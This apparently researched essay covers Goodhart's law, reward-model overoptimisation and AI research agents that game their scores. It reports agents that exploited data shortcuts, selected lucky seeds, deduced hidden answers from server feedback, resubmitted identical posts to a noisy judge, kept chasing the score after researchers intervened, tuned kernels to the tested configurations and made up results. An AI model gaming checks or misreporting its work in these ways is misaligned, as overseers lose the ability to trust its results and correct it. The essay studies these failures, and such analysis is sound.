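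The company takes forward every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. A second threshold, on the true value, separates the candidates that would help patients from the rest. The company wants as many as possible of the candidates it takes forward to be good ones:

share that are good = P(score and true value both exceed their thresholds) / P(score exceeds its threshold)

The threshold on the score also depends on how many compounds the company can test. To advance only the top thousandth, it must test about a thousand compounds for each one it advances, so a company with faster tests can set a stricter threshold.

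Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often improves the share more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. The table below applies their formula to a collection in which 1% of the candidates are good.

| ρ | Candidates tested for each one taken forward | Share of those taken forward that are good |
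|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 35% |

More testing helps less when the test is less valid. With a poor test (ρ = 0.2), a hundredfold increase in testing helps less than raising validity by 0.1. With a fairly good test (ρ = 0.5), a tenfold increase helps about as much as raising validity by 0.1.

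The comparison leaves out cost. Companies know roughly what it costs to test ten times as many compounds, but nobody knows what it would cost to raise ρ by 0.1. One clever change to a cell culture might achieve it, or it might be out of reach. The result also depends on good candidates being rare. Scannell and Bosley limit it to searches in which at most about a tenth of candidates are good, which covers laboratory and animal testing but not late clinical trials.

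### Antibiotics and the falling productivity of drug research

Antibacterial drugs are a striking real example. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million against selected bacterial proteins, but the earlier searches were more productive, according to Scannell, Bosley and colleagues in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. A single test in an infected animal shows whether a compound reaches the bacteria and stops them without harming the host, but a compound that blocks an isolated protein may never get inside the bacterium.

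The comparison is not controlled. The later task was probably harder, because the early drugs had no rivals and later ones had to improve on dozens of existing antibiotics. Hepatitis C is a cleaner example because one new tool enabled the progress. Companies could not practically develop drugs that act directly on the virus until researchers got its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells. This gave companies a test worth running many times, which led to effective drugs.

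Scannell and Bosley built their model to explain a much broader decline. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Research spending per approved drug therefore rose roughly a hundredfold over those 60 years, even though research tools improved enormously. For example, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

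One hypothesis is that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, led to ulcer drugs so effective that companies had little reason to look for more. Tests that predict poorly stay in use because the diseases they represent remain uncured. The average validity of the tests in use therefore falls, and even a small fall could cancel the benefit of much faster testing.

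There are several rival explanations. Companies may have found the easy drugs first. New drugs must also compete with good, cheap old ones, which Scannell and Bosley call the "better than the Beatles" problem. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) also points to stricter ethics and regulation. Until the 1970s, researchers could quickly try a compound in people, the most valid test of all, but later rules required far more work before human trials. This partly overlaps with the validity hypothesis, since it means that companies replaced a good early test with worse ones.

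Scannell and Bosley call the "easy drugs first" explanation circular, because its supporters infer how hard the remaining drugs are from the fall in productivity. But their own hypothesis of declining validity has a similar weakness, because nobody recorded ρ over those decades. Approvals have risen since about 2010, which Scannell and colleagues link partly to genetic methods that match drugs to the right patients. That fits the hypothesis, though regulators' willingness to approve drugs on surrogates may also have contributed. Declining validity could have caused a fall this large, according to the model, but we can't tell from the model how much of the fall it caused.

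### Why companies rarely know the validity of a test

Low-scoring candidates almost never reach patients, so a company can check a test only against high-scoring ones, which makes the test look less valid than it is. If ρ is 0.5 across all candidates and a company takes forward the top thousandth, the scores in that group will all be high and nearly equal, and their correlation with true value will be only about 0.15. A researcher who compared these scores with the trial results would conclude that the test was almost useless, even though selecting by score was the main reason these candidates were better than average.

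Distinguishing a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.6 would take several hundred candidates, all tried in patients, even if the group were unselected. Researchers therefore usually cannot detect differences that have a large effect in the model. Scannell and colleagues concede this, comparing predictive validity to dark matter, which cosmologists infer from its effects. Developers have to estimate validity indirectly, and their estimates may differ by more than 0.1.

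### Picking the best of many

Research agents often look for a single best method rather than a group that passes a threshold. The same model covers this case. If score and true value are both in standard deviations from the average, then

true value = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × *e*

where *e* is a random quantity unrelated to the score, with an average of zero. When a team picks the top scorer among *N* candidates, *e* averages out, and the expected true value is

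ρ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

Suppose one laboratory has a test with a ρ of 0.5 and tries 10,000 candidates. The expected true value of its winner is 0.5 × 3.85, or 1.93 standard deviations above average. A second laboratory tries only 100 candidates, but its test has a ρ of 0.8. Its winner's expected true value is higher, at 0.8 × 2.51, or 2.01 standard deviations above average. The first laboratory would have to try about 20,000 candidates to match that.

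Returns to search diminish quickly, because *m*(*N*) grows roughly as √(2 log *N*). A million candidates would raise *m*(*N*) only to 4.86. Because ρ multiplies the whole expression, the gain from a larger search also depends on how valid the test is. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 1.07 standard deviations of true value when ρ is 0.8, but 0.13 when ρ is 0.1.

In this model, as long as ρ is positive, a larger search finds a better candidate on average. But it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its actual value, so a team that takes the score at face value will overestimate its winner by more. The first laboratory's winner, for example, scores 3.85 but is worth 1.93.

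Yet drugs such as encainide and torcetrapib improved their surrogates and killed patients, so the model must leave something out. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and usually got similar results, which supports their conclusion about validity and speed. But they fixed the relationship between score and true value before the search began, and more search can do harm only if that relationship no longer holds among the candidates the search selects.

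### Four ways the relationship breaks down

This breakdown is commonly called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where the "target" is the proxy, the number people try to raise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the saying covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

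The regressional variant is the disappointment just described. A score combines the true value with some error, so picking the highest scores also favours candidates whose error happened to raise their score. If researchers try hundreds of training methods once each, the winner will usually do less well when they run it again. This happens with every imperfect measure, but on its own it does not make further search harmful.

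In the extremal variant, candidates with extreme scores differ from the ordinary ones on which researchers based their trust in the measure. The researchers may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that bends outside the range they observed, or a different relationship may hold there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. If longer answers are better among those that people have rated, an automatic judge trained on the ratings may learn that longer is always better. A search for the answers that the judge scores highest then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

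A test can also be used outside its domain of validity without any extreme scores. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on fast-growing mouse leukaemia cells, and other laboratories relied on similar tests. Scannell and colleagues observe that the resulting drugs worked well in a few fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but gave little benefit in most advanced cancers. The screen was valid for cancers that resembled its cells, but developers wrongly relied on it for other cancers too.

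The causal variant arises when people change the proxy directly instead of choosing among things that already differ in it. Careful programmers write more tests, so code with many tests tends to be more reliable. Someone who chooses the one with the most tests from ten existing programs will probably get a good one. But an AI agent told to add tests can write ones that pass without checking anything important, an example from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026). Adding tests this way doesn't make the code more reliable, because the original link came from the programmers' care. Beta carotene supplements failed to protect smokers for much the same reason.

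The adversarial variant needs a second party with different aims. For instance, a contract laboratory that earns a fee for every promising compound has a reason to choose test conditions under which compounds look promising. A model under evaluation could behave well only when it recognises a test. Relying on the measure may make it worse, because reliance gives the other party a reason to distort it. The distortion can work through any of the other three mechanisms. Comparing scores with outcomes before anyone has that reason won't reveal it.

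### Rare but very large errors

Search can become useless even if nobody games the measure and its errors have nothing to do with the true value. It is enough for a few of the errors to be very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy *U* as the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*:

*U* = *V* + *X*

The outcome depends on whether *X* is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined wealth of ten billion dollars, one of them is almost certainly a billionaire and the other probably is not. Height is light-tailed, so two strangers with an unusually large combined height are probably both tall.

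Suppose researchers select only candidates with *U* above some threshold, and keep raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of *V* and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of *V* among the selected candidates falls back to the average for all candidates, because the highest scores come from huge errors. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, the expected value of *V* among those selected grows without limit.

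For example, suppose that in the second laboratory above, where ρ is 0.8, one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality, triggers a scoring fault that adds anything from dozens of points to many thousands. If any candidate triggers the fault, the winner will almost always be the one with the largest error, and its expected true value is the average, zero.

| Candidates tried | Chance that none triggers the fault | Winner's expected true value | The same without the fault |
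|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The laboratory does best when it searches around a hundred candidates, and loses all the gain from searching by ten thousand. If it had checked its test on a hundred candidates beforehand, it would most likely have found a correlation of about 0.8 and seen no fault.

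Test scores in AI research are often percentages, so their distribution cannot have an endless tail. But a fault that gives a method 100%, when methods that don't benefit from it reach 60%, has the same effect as an endless tail once the search is large enough to find it.

Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often train language models to score highly with a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible output. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift, by very rarely producing an answer that the reward model vastly overrates.

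Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and mostly did not find them. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, although a test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched deliberately for overrated strings and found only modest scores. These results are somewhat reassuring about the two reward models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. They also think their independence assumption probably fails in practice.

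In the laboratory example, too much search brings the winner's true value back to average. It can fall below average only if the errors and the true value are related, for instance if the candidates that trigger the fault are also unusually bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They too prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

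*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which the correlation between score and goal disappears among the top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum. A weakening correlation therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong, but it is a reason to check the goal directly.

The most pessimistic result concerns systems that act on the world instead of choosing from a list. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable system with a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than one that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designers' wishes. The ignorant system is too incompetent to do much damage, while the capable one can reach outcomes unlike anything in the present world. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all of these outcomes would be much worse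 than what people have now. This assumption is more plausible for a system running an energy grid than for an agent comparing training methods. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives good results, much as the laboratory did best with a search of moderate size.

### Experiments with reward models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the true score changes as a language model is optimised for a higher proxy score. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models provided the proxy scores.

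They raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model itself so that it writes answers the proxy prefers. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score *R*:

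best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at *d* = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so a small reduction in β can move the peak to a much larger *d*.

The first formula resembles the simple selection model with one term added. In best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* grows roughly as √(log *n*), just as *m*(*N*) does. The term α*d* is then the steady gain that the normal model predicts, and −β*d*² is the departure from it. Gao and colleagues interpret the terms in a similar way. They show that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score rises with the proxy by a constant fraction:

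Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This fraction is always positive, so noise alone cannot explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising drift had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A larger language model did not reach its peak any sooner, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

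However, the gold model was also a learned judge, built in much the same way as the proxies. The experiment therefore measured how one model's scores diverge from another's, and could not detect any mistake that both shared. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The gold standard was another model's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its general shape.

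*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for training in which a grader marks answers against a written list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then fell by a few points while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In both cases, researchers measured the gold score on questions of a different kind from those in training. A developer who watched only the training reward, which reached 98% in the medical run, would have seen no sign that the gold score was falling.

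Collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model helps somewhat. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to ten would therefore add as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows the decline but each further round helps less.

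According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues found that when a search optimises an imperfect proxy, the true score can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which behaviours the proxy overrates and whether the search favours them. The survey describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers, which is too strong as a general rule about imperfect proxies.

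Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth searching with a reward model trained on a given amount of data. If *M* is the number of human comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Their derivation treats the task as picking the best of many normal draws using a limited number of comparisons, which is close to the selection model above. In best-of-*n* sampling *K* is roughly log *n*, so searching helps only until the number of answers sampled is comparable to the number of comparisons behind the proxy. After that, the number of comparisons limits the gain, and by this formula 500 times as many would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

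They tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The prediction fitted the peak gold scores very well, but a formula with log *M* in place of its square root did almost as well in several of the tests. The theory also gives the limit for a team that uses its data well and stops in time, and the earlier curves show that a team can do worse if it keeps going.

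### When hard optimisation does no harm

An imperfect proxy is safe to optimise if it ranks candidates in the same order as the target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount, so the top scorer is still the best candidate. A proxy's errors, including poor calibration, matter if they change the ranking, especially near the top.

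The proxy and the target can also be the same. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of mathematics, where the aim is a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker accepts nothing else. More search against such a checker does no harm, however strange the proofs it finds, as long as the checker has no bugs and the statement is the one the mathematicians meant to prove. A search powerful enough to find very unusual proofs is also more likely to find a bug in the checker or a mistake in the statement.

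Even when a proxy's errors change the ranking of candidates, more search can still help, however large the search becomes, if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the target. Researchers can seldom confirm either condition, because both concern rare candidates that an ordinary sample will not contain. A small search is less likely to reach those candidates, so a team that cannot rule out large errors has a reason to stop early, even while the score is still rising.

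A good average score is weak evidence of success when success depends on rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two self-driving systems scored on how closely they imitate human drivers. One predicts a car's position within a wide lane slightly better but handles rare hazards worse. It gets the better average score because wide roads are more common than hazards, so a search that compares thousands of such systems would select it over the safer one.

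## How AI research agents raise a score without meeting the goal

In the reward-model experiments, people fixed the search procedure beforehand, and it could only pick or reinforce high-scoring answers. A research agent, by contrast, reads its scores, works out why one attempt beat another and uses that to write the next, so over a long run it can learn about the test as well as the problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that agents can take or ignore. The paper argues that automated research is especially prone to reward hacking because agents can take a very wide range of actions, their objectives are often vague, and they usually have broad permissions on the computers they use.

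### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

The best-documented case is the April 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Claude shared their findings and raised a score together. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The experiment concerns how people could train an AI system more capable than themselves, even though they make mistakes it could avoid. A small, weak model takes the place of the people and labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model then trains on those labels. If the training goes well, the stronger model uses its existing knowledge to become more accurate than the weak one.

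The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. In the main task, a model read two chatbot replies and predicted which one people had preferred. In two other tasks, it judged whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem was correct. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. Dividing by the gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies small differences. When that gap is 20 points, a lucky run that gains two points of accuracy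 adds 0.1 to the PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

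The comparison favours the agents in some respects. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But the agents cost $22 an hour, far less than a laboratory pays a researcher, so a laboratory could afford many more hours of work from agents than from people.

The varied starting points mattered a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as training a model on its own predictions, and reached a bit less than three times the human score. The selection formula in the previous section assumes that candidates are independent draws, but nine agents trying much the same thing search far less widely than nine independent agents would.

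Many of the agents' methods were sensible attempts at the problem. One, which a person could have proposed and published, had a PGR of 0.78. It estimated how likely each of the weak model's labels was to be right, combined the label with the strong model's initial prediction, and trained the strong model on the resulting probabilities. It then repeated the estimate with the newly trained model.

### How much of the gain carried over

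The agents could not see the correct answers. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR for test examples kept out of training, some of them from other datasets. But they could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to guide the search. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore not strictly a held-out result.

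For a stricter test, the researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the design. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human score. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. That method relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

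The researchers also tried one method at production scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which chat replies are more helpful. The gain of 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-estimating method, which had scored 0.78, well below the best. The method needs the strong model to have clear leanings of its own, and Sonnet's were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those leanings too crudely, by having the model pick A or B without reasoning first.

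The only trial on the kind of model the company deploys found no clear benefit. It tested one method in one way, so some of the agents' ideas might still work on a large model. A later project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success transferring methods to somewhat larger models.

### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and leaked answers

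Some of the agents' other methods raised the score without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones.

Some agents found patterns in the data that revealed the answer. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher and favour that answer. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns from the coding task. They balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, and they collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would dominate. But using many models created a new pattern. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones. Running the code to see whether it worked, as described earlier,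 also gave the answer without the teacher.

Other agents selected lucky runs. A number called a *seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores differently with each seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent that tries 100 seeds can expect its best run to score about 2.51 standard deviations, or 0.13, above the method's average. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. The selected model may be slightly better than the others, but the method is no better, so the next person to use it with a new seed should expect only its average score.

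Agents also used the scores the server returned, which depended on the hidden answers, to deduce some of the answers they were least sure of. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, which would leave little feedback for honest research either. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

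*Out-of-distribution* tests, the standard check for shortcuts, did not catch all of these hacks. These tests use examples noticeably different from those in training. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on them. The mathematics test used problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and the coding test used harder problems than the training set.

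The shortcut probably still worked because the new problems differed in source or difficulty but not in the feature the agents had exploited. If a model usually finds the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, the most common answer will tend to be right on the AIME too. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there, so the test's designer needs some idea of what the shortcut might be. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several kinds of data and then testing on entirely new datasets. Their own transfer test was stronger because the agents had developed those methods on chat replies, so the 0.94 on mathematics is unlikely to come from a shortcut specific to mathematics problems.

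METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, saw similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated before release. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment, or used strategies that the task ruled out, to get a better result. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's capabilities therefore depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. METR also believes that a model's instructions can affect the rate, so the figure does not describe the model alone. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's text before publication.

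### Chasing luck on a leaderboard

In August 2026, the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact described three of its own automated research runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how they would be scored. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every submission on a held-out measure and posted it to a leaderboard, and the agents could read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

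That is too much for a person to read closely, so the researchers used "check-ins". They copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was working on. A second model then rated the answer and the agent's behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing what the researchers wanted).

In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented concepts, each combining attributes such as a colour, an animal and a shape, without making the model less coherent. Scores rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed behaviour the researcher had not noticed, though none of it ruined the run. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had dismissed the public measure as uninformative and begun optimising directly for the held-out one. A third had concluded that the held-out measure was mostly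 noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions, hoping one would score well by chance.

In a more open-ended run, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread to AI safety researchers who use it. A language model judged the posts. After about 150 submissions, the content had barely changed. The agents had studied the judge, found that it gave varying scores to the same text, and begun resubmitting identical posts until one set a new record. Like seed selection, this raised the score through luck, but it didn't require any retraining.

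The researchers intervened to ask for better research, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. When the researchers later repeated the task with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions, the result was much the same. One agent in the repeat, which had restarted with a fresh context, began collecting data from an online forum, but it went back to trying to raise its score after it lost first place. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have encouraged this behaviour, because they had fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for arguments on only one side.

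In the most successful of the three runs, the agents had to train a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) into a model and make it survive further training on other data. They reached the top of the scale almost at once, so for most of the run the score could not measure further improvement. They then devised their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoor last. They did roughly the same when the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer.

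Arcadia thinks that agents with no score left to raise were free to pursue the task's purpose. That is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in other ways. Whether a backdoor survives is a much clearer question than what would make a blog post about influence better, and harder tests follow naturally from it. Separating these explanations would require running the same task with and without a saturated measure. The agents had also taken over the choice of measure, which people usually make themselves. They seem to have chosen well in this case, but the researchers found this hard to confirm because the agents' descriptions of their work had become almost unreadable by late in the run.

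An agent can also answer a check-in falsely, and asking whether it is chasing the score may prompt it to say that it is. A string of near-identical submissions is better evidence than anything an agent reports about itself. The check-ins were probably most useful for helping the researchers decide where in the record to look.

### Programs tuned to the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often apparent gains disappear when conditions change slightly. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Nobody told the models to game the test. The procedure was simple hill-climbing. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model was given the current best kernel and its detailed results, then wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only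 if it scored higher.

Each task scored kernels on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and held one configuration back until the search was over. The instructions called for kernels that would work for any configuration. In 53 cases, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the configurations used in the search. The gain carried over to the held-out configuration in 37 cases, sometimes with very large speed-ups, but not in the other 16, all of which Gallego examined.

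| Why the gain did not carry over | Cases | Example of speed relative to the original: in the search, then held out |
|---|---|---|
| The model tuned the kernel for the tested configurations and neglected others | 9 | 8.14 times, then 0.90 times |
| The kernel gave wrong answers in the untested configuration | 2 | 36.5 times, then wrong |
| The approach suited the statistics of the test data | 3 | 6.87 times, then 1.02 times |
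| The hardware left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 times, then 1.01 times |

In the example in the top row, a quantity called the degree was 2 in every configuration the search used. Opus wrote a fast path for degree 2, noting that this was the benchmark case, and left a slow general path for everything else. The held-out configuration had degree 3, so it took the slow path. The rules forbade building such values into the program in advance, and Opus complied literally by writing a kernel that reads the degree at run time and then chooses a path.

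Models can produce the same failure without any sign of choosing to. In another task, Opus rewrote a routine that the kernel used three times in the tested mode and 15 times in the held-out mode. The new version doubled the speed in the tested mode. In the held-out mode, it needed more fast memory than the chip had and ran at a third of the original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning, and the code contains no line that detects the test.

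The instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. In four cases, models wrote special code for that configuration and passed the held-out test. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the tasks, the special code disappeared in all four cases. One kernel's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. Hiding the configuration helps less when it comes from a short list of well-known standards, because a model can guess it.

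Gallego also derives how large a test would have to be for its score to be trustworthy after a search. Suppose scores lie within a range of width *B*, the test uses *N* configurations drawn at random, and the search receives *k* bits of feedback. Then, except with probability β, no candidate's true average falls below its measured score by more than

*r* = *B*√(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*))

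A search that runs for ten rounds, with only a win or loss reported for each new version, receives ten bits of feedback. With three configurations and β = 0.05, *r* is 1.33*B*, which is more than the whole range and so guarantees nothing. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The models actually received exact speeds, which raises the number to about 67,000. The bound covers the worst case, and most of the kernels did carry over. But Gallego also proves that no guarantee can be much better in general, because a search can inflate its score at nearly this rate if the programs can identify individual test cases.

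The 30% failure rate is a rough estimate. Even if all 53 results were independent, the true rate could be from about 20% to 44%. Gallego also used only one type of chip and ran each model once per task. In a small repeat, the model working on the degree task failed again by almost exactly the same margin, using a different shortcut. *JustGoal* (2026) cites a much cruder example, a kernel by GPT-5.5 that appeared 374 times faster than the original. The kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but for the input shapes used in the test, it returned its input unchanged.

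### Research without an easy score

Much research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble what a certain kind of model expects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for graphics chips to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

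The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and wrote up negative findings that the evidence could not support. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

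The agents did this despite mostly sound criticism. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the points the human authors later made. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were accurate but of little interest. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

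Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. Five times, a subordinate agent made up or misrepresented a result, but the lead agent, which had been instructed to check results, caught every case. Some of the co-authors thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, since it produces a finished paper without answering the research question. The others reserved the term for deceiving the reviewer. That definition is more useful here because it separates poor judgement from cheating.

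Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had most of the same problems, which makes it less likely that the original model or the software around it caused them.

Owen and Bye describe an open-ended, scored task in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The agents had not seen this technique. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's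 gain, but its method slowed training, and the figure was 15% at equal running time. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

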